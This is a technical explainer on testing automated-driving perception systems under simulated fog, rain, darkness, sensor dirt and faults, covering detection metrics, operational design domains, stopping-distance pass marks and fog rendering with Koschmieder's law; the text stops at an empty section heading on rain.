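# Testing a perception system under simulated degradation of its environment

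## What a degradation test is and what it asks

A perception system combines sensors with learned software to report which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Automated cars, drones and delivery robots all depend on such systems. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar (an instrument that measures distance with laser pulses). Fog, rain, darkness, mud on a lens or a failing chip can make their signals less informative. Any such change is called a degradation, and engineers want to learn its effects before the system encounters it in traffic.

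A degradation test deliberately applies a disturbance of known kind and strength to a perception system's environment and measures the effect on the system's output. Like every test of perception, it also needs a scenario, reference data that record what was really there, and a criterion for judging the result. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) organizes the field along these three axes.

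Most of the research concerns road vehicles, so take a car that drives through a town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimate the stopping distance in metres as

d = v·r/3.6 + v²/(250·f),

where v is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. With a reaction time of one second and their friction values of 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet, the car needs about 27 m on a dry road and 54 m on a wet one. (The wet value is on the pessimistic side: they give 0.1 to 0.6 as the range for wet or icy asphalt.) Rain is therefore doubly awkward. It lengthens the distance at which the car has to recognise the pedestrian, and it tends to shorten the distance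 at which the car can.

### From the street to a list of objects

Light reflected from the pedestrian's coat travels through the air, the camera lens and a mosaic of tiny colour filters (the Bayer filter) to the image sensor, which turns it into electrical signals. An image signal processor then reconstructs the full colour of every pixel and balances the bright and dark parts of the picture. A neural network takes the finished image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1.

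A lidar fires a laser pulse, detects the echo with a photodetector, and calculates distance from the delay. Light returns from a pedestrian 40 m away after roughly 0.27 microseconds. A scanning mechanism repeats this in many directions to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The car that recorded nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, carried six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar that completed 20 sweeps a second, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). Software processes the points and images together or separately and produces a list of objects with their positions, sizes, headings and speeds. In a modular system, the driving software plans from this list without processing the images. Some newer systems go from sensor data to steering in one learned step, so testers have no intermediate result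 to inspect.

Degradation can enter this chain at three places. Between the object and the sensor, fog droplets lower the pedestrian's contrast in the image by scattering light out of the path, and they weaken the laser pulse on its way out and back. On the sensor, mud or a water drop blocks or bends light in one part of the view, and the affected part stays the same as the car moves. Inside the sensor, pixels fail, noise grows, a laser diode loses power, or a timing fault drops whole frames.

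Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the causes differently, into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They put fog and dirt under "environment" because safety standards treat fog differently from a broken component. A dead pixel is a fault in the strict sense of ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics. Fog falls under ISO 21448, which covers "triggering conditions", circumstances that make a system behave dangerously although no part of it is broken. Fog and darkness affect radar much less than the other two sensors, but dirt on its cover weakens the signal, and reflections from nearby surfaces can produce ghost objects.

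Whatever its origin, the damage causes a few kinds of error in the object list. A pedestrian may be missing, or may be listed where nobody is standing. A box may have the wrong position, size, speed or label, or it may be correct but arrive late. Vassilev and colleagues connect these errors with their consequences on the road: false detections can cause phantom braking, missed detections a failure to react, and misjudged positions a collision. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 m every second, so a detection that arrives half a second late takes about 7 m from the distance available for stopping.

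### Scoring the list

Testers measure the errors by comparing the list with the reference data. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the system found. If ten pedestrians are in view and seven of them are on the list, recall is 0.7. *Precision* is the share of reported objects that exist. The two trade off against each other, because accepting low-confidence boxes adds both real pedestrians and false detections to the list.

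*Average precision* puts the trade-off into one number. The tester ranks all boxes by confidence, works down the ranking, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. Suppose there are two pedestrians, and the detector returns a correct box at confidence 0.9, a phantom at 0.8 and another correct box at 0.6. Precision is 1 at the first correct box and 0.67 at the second, where two of the three boxes so far are correct. Each pedestrian accounts for half of the recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. If fog then hides the pedestrian detected at 0.6, the score falls to 0.5. Benchmarks usually report the mean over all object classes, and some leave out part of the curve; *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, excludes the parts where recall or precision is below 10 percent.

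All this depends on a rule for when a predicted box matches a true one, and benchmarks use different rules. nuScenes uses the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground and averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The Waymo Open Dataset uses *intersection over union*, the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives Waymo's thresholds as 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 0.6 m deep and is predicted 0.3 m too far back. The two boxes share 0.3 m of a combined 0.9 m, so their intersection over union is 0.33, which fails Waymo's rule, but the prediction passes all four nuScenes limits. A degradation that mainly blurs positions will therefore look serious on Waymo and harmless on nuScenes.

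Some systems label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and they are usually scored by the *mean intersection over union* across classes. For example, ten pixels of a 100-pixel image show a pedestrian, and the system labels eight pixels "pedestrian", six of them correctly. For the pedestrian class, the intersection is 6 and the union is 12, which gives 0.5. For the background, they are 88 and 94, which gives 0.94. The mean is a respectable 0.72, even though the system missed four of the ten pedestrian pixels.

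Adding fog can also change which objects are scored. The nuScenes evaluation leaves out annotated objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, which is fair on clean data. But if a tester recounts the returns after adding fog, a pedestrian completely hidden by the fog is left out too, and the system isn't penalized for the most serious kind of miss.

### Why testers simulate, and how

A perception system can be tested by driving it in real bad weather, but Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021), who work on autonomous racing cars, object in *Worsening Perception* that real weather "cannot be scheduled" and that testing whenever the right conditions happen to occur lacks rigour. Dangerous cases are also rare. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres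 on the road to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that driving would expose other people to the failures the test is meant to find.

Another reason to use simulation, and probably the best one for a degradation test, is that it can produce the identical scene with and without the degradation, so the degradation is the only possible cause of a difference between the two scores. A real foggy day also differs from a clear one in its traffic, light and pedestrians' clothes.

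Testers have four ways of going about it, and these differ mainly in what they leave real.

- *Altering recorded data.* Software adds fog, noise or dirt to frames from an actual drive. The street, the pedestrian and the sensor's ordinary behaviour stay real, and only the degradation is computed. The reference labels stay valid too, since computed fog moves nobody.
- *Building a virtual scene.* A driving simulator such as CARLA computes the street, the weather and the sensor signals. The software under test is the only real part.
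- *Replacing perception by a model of its errors.* The simulator knows where everything is, and a statistical model removes or displaces objects as a degraded system would. The driving software stays real; sensors and perception software drop out.
- *Exposing real sensors to artificial weather or damage.* Spray rigs, fog chambers and scratched lenses keep both the sensor and its physical encounter with the disturbance real, though the rain comes from a nozzle.

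Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, argue for error models because they take less computation than a synthetic camera, which has to produce images at the full resolution and rate of the physical one. In their notation, the perceived world is the true world plus an error, W̃ = W + E, and the driving software responds to W̃. If the model draws E from the right distribution, the simulation doesn't need to render rain. However, someone has to measure the errors in fog before a model can reproduce them. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends artificial rain because it is controllable and repeatable, and the sensor still gets physically wet.

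In practice, tests can combine these categories. Fursa and colleagues add computed water drops and fading light to a camera feed with a delay of under 8 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use on board a moving vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from common labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" which components of an experiment are simulated, so they have to check the sensor, scene, road users and vehicle separately.

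Another choice applies to all four. In an *open-loop test*, the system processes fixed sensor data, and its output doesn't affect what it senses next. The recorded car approaches the pedestrian at the recorded speed, whatever the detector outputs. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes, the pedestrian grows more slowly in the image, and the detector has more time to respond. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they suit questions about detection, but they cannot show whether the car would stop. They also don't reliably identify the right cases for closer study, since Lambertenghi and colleagues cite work in which offline and online evaluation disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

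Every method substitutes something artificial for something real. The difference between a simulated observation or outcome and its real counterpart is called the *sim-to-real gap*, and it can make a test result wrong in two ways. If the simulated fog is too mild, the car passes a test it would fail on the road, which gives engineers false confidence. If the fog is too harsh or unrealistic in some other way, the car fails a test it would pass on the road. This failure is a false alarm, and engineers then spend time on a problem that the simulator caused.

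How a simulation looks is a poor guide to the size of this gap. Fursa and colleagues call visual realism largely irrelevant because the software behind the detector receives only objects and distances, so the simulation needs to reproduce the change in the detector's performance. They seem correct, but their standard is more demanding than visual realism, which anyone can judge by eye. Confirming how fog affects a detector takes measurements in real fog, for which there are several methods. Of the 235 studies in the survey, only 61 report metrics from more than one relevant family: sensor and perception output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

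### Three meanings of "still works"

Asking whether a perception system still works in fog may mean asking whether it still detects pedestrians. Recall and average precision measure this.

They may also be asking whether the car still acts safely, and the scores are a weak guide to that. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) calls current perception metrics inadequate for deciding whether perception is good enough for safe decisions. One reason is that recall doesn't reflect the timing of misses. With 20 sweeps a second, the pedestrian appears in 40 sweeps over two seconds. A detector that misses every fourth sweep has a recall of 0.75, and so does one that misses ten in a row. The single-sweep gaps are trivial, but during the ten-sweep gap the car drives 7 m without any pedestrian on its list. Piazzoni and colleagues add that most objects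 around a car are irrelevant to its next manoeuvre, and that an error is critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. A pedestrian mislabelled as a post, for example, does no harm if the car stops anyway. The amount of error that is tolerable also depends on the driving software, so they test perception and driving software together.

Finally, a test may measure whether the system detects that its own perception has degraded. This ability, called degradation detection, can prevent a collision even when the car's detector has got worse. If fog and rain cut the distance at which the car recognises pedestrians to 30 m, then at 50 km/h on a wet road it will hit them, because it needs 54 m to stop. At 30 km/h it needs 23 m by the same formula, so it will stop in time. But it will slow down only if something signals that its perception has degraded. It could instead hand over to a human driver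 on leaving its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, but the degradation must be detected for that too.

A US investigation shows why this matters. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to recognise degraded vision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into that software in October 2024 and had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the impact, or both. It describes further crashes, found in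 Tesla's responses, in which the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that there is a defect, but it has raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the step required before it can seek a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

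The follow-up letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), expresses the three meanings as quantities. It asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes, once an obscured stretch comes into view, to recognise the problem, to alert the driver and to disengage, and what braking or steering it has carried out by then. Because the tester places the fog in a simulated test, the exact frame at which these intervals start is known, whereas on a public road the starting moment is hard to establish afterwards.

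## Choosing the conditions and the pass mark

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A tester needs a longer list of conditions, with a strength for each and a distance at which detection counts as good enough. The list comes first because a simulator produces only the conditions someone has specified.

### The operational design domain

The manufacturer begins by stating where and when the car may drive itself, which is called its operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets a common form for this statement. The draft for comment (ISO, 2022) divides the domain into three parts: scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own speed).

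Under the draft's rules, an attribute includes everything below it in the hierarchy, so a manufacturer that enters only "rainfall" has also accepted cloudbursts. A car built only for light rain needs the entry "below 2.5 mm/h". Entries may also depend on each other. In ISO's example, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain.

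The system can be tested at each boundary of its domain. The draft calls for tests within the domain, across its boundary and outside it. If the town car's domain ends at 7.6 mm/h of rain, the tester runs the car at 2 and 7 mm/h, then increases the rain past 7.6 mm/h during a drive, and finally tries to switch the system on at 20 mm/h to check that it stays off.

### Triggering conditions, sensor by sensor

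The tester turns to ISO 21448 to examine how rain could make the car miss a pedestrian, because an entry for moderate rain doesn't cover this. The standard requires manufacturers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026).

An analysis under this standard separates a triggering condition from the weakness it exposes. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2025) gives the example of a car with a lidar that has to avoid a cyclist on a two-lane country road, with a truck approaching and patches of fog. The triggering conditions are fog, which adds noise to the point cloud, and a wet surface, which lengthens braking. The weaknesses are that the lidar performs worse in rain and fog and that the detector was trained on too few such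 scenes. This distinction is useful because engineers can retrain the detector but cannot remove the fog.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) gives a systematic way to find the conditions, which is to consider the vehicle and its sensors, the surroundings, and the object that the sensors have to recognise. For the town car, examples are a heavy load in the boot that tilts the sensors, rain, and a pedestrian's dark coat. The tester then groups the conditions by the physical principle through which they disturb each sensor, and picks a representative from each group. For cameras, the framework covers obstruction, loss of contrast and detail, and overexposure. Its lidar cases are weak echoes from the target, noise, and echoes from things that are not targets, such as raindrops. All five of its radar cases concern the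 strength and path of reflections rather than kinds of weather, so a tester who lists only weather would miss most of the conditions that disturb a radar.

The following list for the town car draws mainly on the Japanese framework and on the fault taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues.

| Condition | Severity in | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | metres of visibility | lower contrast | shorter range, fewer points | little effect |
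| Rain | mm/h | drops on the lens, lower contrast | echoes from drops, shorter range | water on the cover weakens the signal |
| Darkness | lux | noise, lower contrast | little effect | no effect |
| Low sun | degrees above the horizon | glare, overexposure | little effect | no effect |
| Dark coat | percent of light reflected | low contrast at night | weak or missing echoes | little effect |
| Metal walls and barriers | position and size | little effect | little effect | ghost objects |
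| Dirt on the sensor | percent of surface covered | blocked view | blocked beams | weaker signal |

ISO 34502, the companion standard for scenario-based evaluation, distinguishes between disturbances of perception, traffic and vehicle stability. BSI's *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* gives the standard's scope as limited-access highways, where pedestrians should not be crossing. The Japanese association extended its own framework to ordinary roads in 2023 and added pedestrian scenarios in 2026, so that framework suits the town car better.

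### Combinations, wear and faults

Conditions also occur together, in too many combinations to test them all. Six conditions at five strengths each give 15,625 combinations. Testing them only in pairs reduces this to 375, which is feasible, but it is better to choose pairs by physical reasoning, looking for those in which one condition removes what the system needs to cope with the other.

Night and rain are worth testing together because the headlights provide most of the light, and the drops scatter part of it back into the camera before it reaches the pedestrian. With low sun on a wet road, sunlight reaches the camera both directly and by reflection from the road, and overexposure can spread to the part of the image that contains the pedestrian's legs. The simulation has to apply rain to all sensors in the same run and at the same strength. If the camera gets 10 mm/h of rain and the lidar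 gets none, the lidar will compensate for the camera in a way that it could not on the road.

The next conditions to consider are wear and faults. A lidar's laser diode loses power with age, which shortens the lidar's range. Vibration and heat shift sensors out of alignment, so that the camera and the lidar place the same pedestrian in different spots. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that inject such faults and environmental disturbances into recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The tester also has to choose when each fault occurs and how long it lasts, because a permanently dead row of pixels is a different problem from a connector that fails for half a second at a time.

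*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to provide evidence that wear will not reduce sensing performance below the required minimum during the vehicle's lifetime. Passing with new sensors is therefore not enough, and the fog tests should also be run with a worn lidar.

### Where the entries come from, and what never gets in

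Weather records for the intended area show which conditions occur there, how strong they become and how often they occur. The frequencies matter later for weighting the failures. However, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), the British forerunner of ISO 34503, warns that rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rain at the car may be much heavier than the average at the gauge. It requires any stated rain intensity to include the time interval and the area over which it holds.

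Field reports include conditions that weather stations don't record. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) derives an initial typology of possible crash causes from California's disengagement reports, which describe occasions when automated driving ended during a test. HASS COE, a US Department of Transportation centre for the safety of automated systems, planned to add crash reports next. Neither source records failures that go unnoticed, as may happen when a car fails to see a pedestrian who stays on the pavement.

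ISO 21448 uses "area 3" for scenarios that are unsafe and unknown. If nobody lists smoke from a burning field, for example, no simulator renders it, the results don't show that it is missing, and the share of passed tests stays as high as before. According to ISO's draft, no practical definition of a domain covers everything that a car will meet.

Automated search helps somewhat. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scene layouts in the Unity game engine and flags any in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary. This can find an unforeseen arrangement of obstacles, but it can test the effect of smoke only if somebody has included smoke among the things the generator can vary.

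The Japanese framework limits evaluation to events that are both foreseeable and preventable, and calls for developers to collect unforeseen events for later improvement. This is a sensible division of responsibility, but what counts as unforeseeable depends a good deal on how thoroughly someone looked for possible events.

### Severity in physical units

Each condition on the list needs a strength. Fog is best specified by visibility, the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 5 percent. BSI calls the same quantity meteorological optical range and defines it as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5 percent. Its suggested classes for rain are light (below 2.5 mm/h), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. BSI has since turned the document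 containing these values into *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to the international standard.

If a condition is specified in a physical unit, the tester can calculate its effect at the relevant distance. When visibility is 100 m, a pedestrian 30 m away keeps about 41 percent of the original contrast (0.05 raised to the power 30/100). This falls to 17 percent when visibility is 50 m.

Many image benchmarks instead follow ImageNet-C, a collection of computed image corruptions, and rate severity from 1 to 5. "Fog, severity 3" doesn't correspond to any particular weather, so a tester cannot tell whether it lies inside the operational design domain, look up how often it occurs, or give the lidar the same fog as the camera.

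The levels aren't even comparable with each other, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, demonstrate. They bring together three families of degradation that different research communities had developed separately:

- 19 synthetic operators in the style of ImageNet-C, which their designers built as stress tests for recognition software;
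- 24 perceptual distortions from research on image quality, with steps chosen to look distinct to a human viewer;
- 16 failures of real cameras and imaging systems, which follow the physical or electronic origin of the damage more closely.

The taxonomy describes each degradation by its cause and its visible effect. The cause lies in the environment, the sensor and its optics, the image processing, or the subsequent data transfer. The effect is noise, blur, obstruction or one of eight other categories. Both descriptions are necessary because the same effect can have different causes. For example, a badly focused lens blurs objects according to their distance, movement during the exposure blurs them along the direction of movement, and excessive smoothing by the image processor often blurs the whole picture evenly. A detector that works on images with a computed "Gaussian blur" may still fail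 on the first two kinds, though all three look similar.

Becker and colleagues then applied the degradations to 5,000 everyday photographs and measured the change at every level. Nominal level 3 was barely measurable in one implementation and severe in another. Within the ImageNet-C family, frost at level 4 was milder than frost at level 3 by two of their three measures. The measures also rank the degradations differently. Peak signal-to-noise ratio compares images pixel by pixel and falls as the damage grows. On this measure, the weakest fog (13.9 dB) is more damaging than the strongest Gaussian blur (20.8 dB). On LPIPS, a learned measure of perceived difference that rises with the damage, the blur (0.54) is much worse than the fog (0.21).

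Measuring the distortion makes an arbitrary scale more transparent but doesn't make it a physical one. Becker and colleagues treat their measurements as descriptions, not as predictions of how hard the detector's task becomes.

Physical units have weaknesses too. Visibility refers to light that people can see, but a lidar works at another wavelength, so the tester must convert the value. Rain at 10 mm/h can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones. Dirt and faults have no weather unit, but the tester can specify them by the share of the lens covered, the number of dead pixels or the percentage of laser power lost.

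### The 30 m requirement

The town car passes if it recognises the pedestrian early enough to stop. Its speed of 50 km/h is 13.9 m/s. Allow a delay t of 0.5 s between the first correct detection and full braking, and a deceleration a of 5 m/s² on the wet road. The distance it needs is then

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 5) = 6.9 + 19.3 = 26.2 m.

The requirement, rounded up to leave a margin, is that the pedestrian appears on the object list by 30 m and stays there. The 3.8 m margin is thin. At this speed the vehicle covers it in 0.27 s, or about five sweeps of a 20 Hz lidar, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that bad weather delays detections as well as preventing them. The 30 m is also measured from the front bumper, so a roof sensor mounted 2 m behind it has to detect the pedestrian at 32 m.

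The earlier figure of 54 m for a wet road assumed a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of about 2.4 m/s². The 30 m requirement assumes braking at 5 m/s², which needs a friction coefficient of about 0.51, and a fairly good wet road provides that. The requirement is therefore a minimum for decent conditions, and a tester who expects worn tyres or polished asphalt should raise it.

The 5 m/s² figure has a precedent in the United Nations regulation, which bases its minimum detection ranges on it, such as 60 m at 80 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h. The regulation doesn't state a delay, but with a delay of 0.5 s the formula matches its ranges to within about 2 m at 80 km/h and above. At 60 km/h the formula gives 36 m and the regulation requires 46 m, so the town car's pass mark is not cautious by that standard. The comparison is only an analogy, since the regulation applies to roads closed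 to pedestrians.

The pass mark changes considerably with speed and grip. The table gives the distance in metres for the same delay of 0.5 s. Its last column uses a friction coefficient of 0.3, the lowest at which the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association expects an automated car to remain stable.

| Speed | Dry road (7.4 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) | Slippery road (2.9 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
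| 30 km/h | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 50 km/h | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| 70 km/h | 35 | 48 | 75 |
| 100 km/h | 66 | 91 | 147 |

A system that detects the pedestrian at 30 m passes at 50 km/h on the wet road, but on the slippery one it detects the pedestrian 10 m too late. The pass mark therefore depends on the speed, surface and scenario, and a single number would be wrong for most combinations. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested learned driving models with noise added to their sensor data and found that a single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. Judging a system by its overall average can be too lenient. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* warns that a guarantee obtained on one mixture of distances, weather and places holds only for data with a similar mixture, so a detector can meet its target overall and miss it in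 fog.

The scenario must also allow the car to avoid the collision. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no detector can prevent the collision, and the run measures the driving policy and the brakes. A test of perception needs the pedestrian in open view from well beyond 30 m.

### Passing by slowing down

Degradation detection gives the car another way to pass, which is to slow down in time. The United Nations regulation expects this of lane-keeping systems, which must adapt their maximum speed to the actual detection range and the available braking. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives the highest safe value at a detection range R:

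v = −a·t + √(a²·t² + 2·a·R).

If fog cuts the range to 15 m, the wet-road values give 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

"In time" needs a definition, or almost any system will pass. Suppose the car enters a fog bank at 50 km/h, takes one second to recognise the problem and then brakes gently at 2 m/s². It travels 14 m before it reacts and another 23 m before it slows to 36 km/h, and over those 37 m it is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. A strict criterion requires the car to reach the safe speed before the range drops. The car can do this in gradually thickening fog, but in a sudden bank only if it recognises the bank from outside. ISO's draft likewise calls for the system to forecast the approaching boundary of its domain early enough to respond.

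The tester should also run the same street in clear air, because a car that crawls everywhere would pass every fog test.

### The same steps for a runway camera

The same procedure works for systems that don't operate on roads, such as a camera that has to find the runway from an approaching aircraft. The camera's operational design domain specifies the types of runway, the approach angle, the time of day and the lowest visibility. The triggering conditions include fog, low sun behind the runway and snow over the markings. A plausible combination is dusk with a wet runway that reflects the sky. Examples of wear are a scratched window and a camera that has shifted in its mount.

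To set the pass mark, suppose that the aircraft descends at 3 degrees and 70 m/s and must abandon the landing if it hasn't detected the runway by a height of 60 m. At that height it is 60/tan 3° = 1,145 m from the touchdown point. Allowing two seconds to confirm the detection adds 140 m, so the camera must detect the runway from about 1,300 m away. This distance doesn't depend on braking and depends little on speed, but a flatter approach of 2.5 degrees would add about 230 m.

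The system can also pass by recognising that the runway is not in sight and climbing away before it descends below 60 m. In fog with a visibility of 800 m, an unlit runway keeps less than 1 percent of its contrast at 1,300 m, so climbing away is the only realistic way to pass.

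## Degrading camera images

The easiest way to test the town car in fog is to take a recording from a clear day and compute how each frame would have looked in fog. Of the conditions that can be simulated this way, fog is the best understood, because it has an accepted formula with a physical unit. The models for most other conditions are cruder.

### Fog

Consider a ray of light on its way from the pedestrian's coat to the camera. In every metre, the droplets scatter a fraction β, the extinction coefficient, out of the ray. They also scatter daylight from the surroundings into it. Over a great distance the gain and the loss balance, and every object takes on the brightness of the fog itself, A, which researchers call the atmospheric light. The gain per metre must therefore be βA, and the brightness I of the ray changes with the distance x as

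dI/dx = −βI + βA.

If the ray leaves the coat with brightness J and travels d metres, it arrives with

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, and the transmission t is the share of the coat's light that reaches the camera. The formula is known as Koschmieder's law. According to *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, Koschmieder established the corresponding relation for contrast in 1924. At a distance equal to the visibility, t is 0.05 by definition, so β = ln 20 / visibility, or about 3 divided by the visibility in metres.

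Suppose the pedestrian stands 30 m away in front of a wall. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the coat has a brightness of 50, the wall 150 and the fog 200.

| Visibility | β per metre | t at 30 m | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 0 | 1 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 0.58 | 113 | 171 | 58 |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 0.41 | 139 | 180 | 41 |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.17 | 175 | 192 | 17 |

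The difference in brightness between coat and wall shrinks in proportion to t, and halving the visibility squares t. If the wall stands 60 m away instead of 30, fog with a visibility of 50 m makes it almost as bright as the fog, and the difference is 23 rather than 17. The pedestrian then appears as a grey silhouette on white, as people do in real fog. A filter that applied the same t to the whole picture would not reproduce this effect, so the tester needs a depth map, which gives the distance of every pixel.

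### Where the distances come from

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded with a pair of cameras. The depth map computed from the two views had large holes and errors. To repair it, they discarded pixels whose colours disagreed between the views, divided the image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, and fitted a plane to every patch with enough valid depths. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a reliable patch close to it in colour and position. Finally, they smoothed the transmission (the fraction of light that passes through the fog to the camera) without blurring it across the outlines of objects.

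A segmentation network not trained on fog scored a mean intersection over union of 34.9 percent on real foggy photographs. Training on simulated fog raised this to 36.2 percent with crudely filled depth and 37.8 percent with refined depth.

*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) notes that datasets commonly measure depth from the image plane, whereas fog acts along the line of sight. The simulation therefore has to convert depth to line-of-sight distance, a step that is easy to forget. For a pedestrian at a depth of 30 m and 30 degrees to the side, the light travels 34.6 m.

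A neural network can also estimate depth from a single image. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared such a network with one that fills the gaps between lidar points. The gap-filling network was more accurate on the street, with a mean relative error of 5 percent compared with 15 percent for the single-image network. But it placed parts of the sky at 40 to 50 m, so the fogged image would have kept a clear sky above a foggy road. They chose the single-image network, which put the sky beyond 2,000 m. This choice is sensible for the image as a whole, but it makes the simulated fog less accurate on pedestrians. For a pedestrian 30 m away at 50 m visibility, a 15 percent depth error could change t from 0.17 to anywhere between 0.13 and 0.22.

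Some pipelines do not use measured depth. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) replaces it with a gradient from 160 m at the top of the image to zero at the bottom. For a level camera 1.5 m above the road with a vertical field of view of 40 degrees, this gradient places our pedestrian at 70 to 80 m, more than twice the true distance. The paper also gives β as 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 m, but the formula gives 0.030, so the simulated fog corresponds to a visibility of 80 m. Testers reusing such code should recompute β.

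The atmospheric light needs an estimate too. Sakaridis and colleagues took it from a pixel of the image, but their method sometimes picked one that wasn't sky. Sunny scenes also failed, because they kept their hard shadows under the fog. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images had both an overcast sky and a valid sky pixel. Mohamed and Huang found that sampling a blue sky produces blue fog. In more than 2,000 real foggy images, the average red, green and blue values were nearly equal, so they set the atmospheric light to a neutral grey and limit its brightness to the range found in those images.

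Studies usually give fog severity as a visibility, which makes them comparable, but their verbal labels are inconsistent. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) labels a visibility of 300 to 500 m "heavy", while *FogDrive* (2026) labels 165 m "light". *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) goes down to 30 m, where our pedestrian keeps 5 percent of the contrast, compared with at least 74 percent in the construction-site dataset's "heavy" fog.

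### What Koschmieder's law leaves out

The law describes uniform fog in uniform daylight. Real fog drifts in banks, and a tester can imitate these banks by varying β in a smooth random pattern. Mohamed and Huang list several models of this kind, including one in which the fog's density also changes with height.

At night, the single value A no longer makes sense, because street lamps and headlights have different colours and light only parts of the fog. Each lamp also has a glow around it, which *Enhancing Visibility in Nighttime Haze Images* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) models with a third term in its formula. The paper's software treats pixels above 80 percent of full brightness as light sources, spreads their light with a function that describes how fog scatters light from a single point, and adds the result to the picture. This matters for the town car because the glow of an oncoming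 headlight can cover a pedestrian next to it, whom the daytime formula would only dim.

Koschmieder's law also assumes that each photon from the coat either arrives directly or is lost. *Monte Carlo simulation of light scattering in the atmosphere* (2013) points out that this simplification fails in fog and rain, where light can scatter several times and still reach the detector. This scattered light blurs outlines, so an image computed with Koschmieder's law is pale but too sharp. Full calculations of light transport take a lot of memory and time, according to Mohamed and Huang.

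### Rain in the air and drops on the glass

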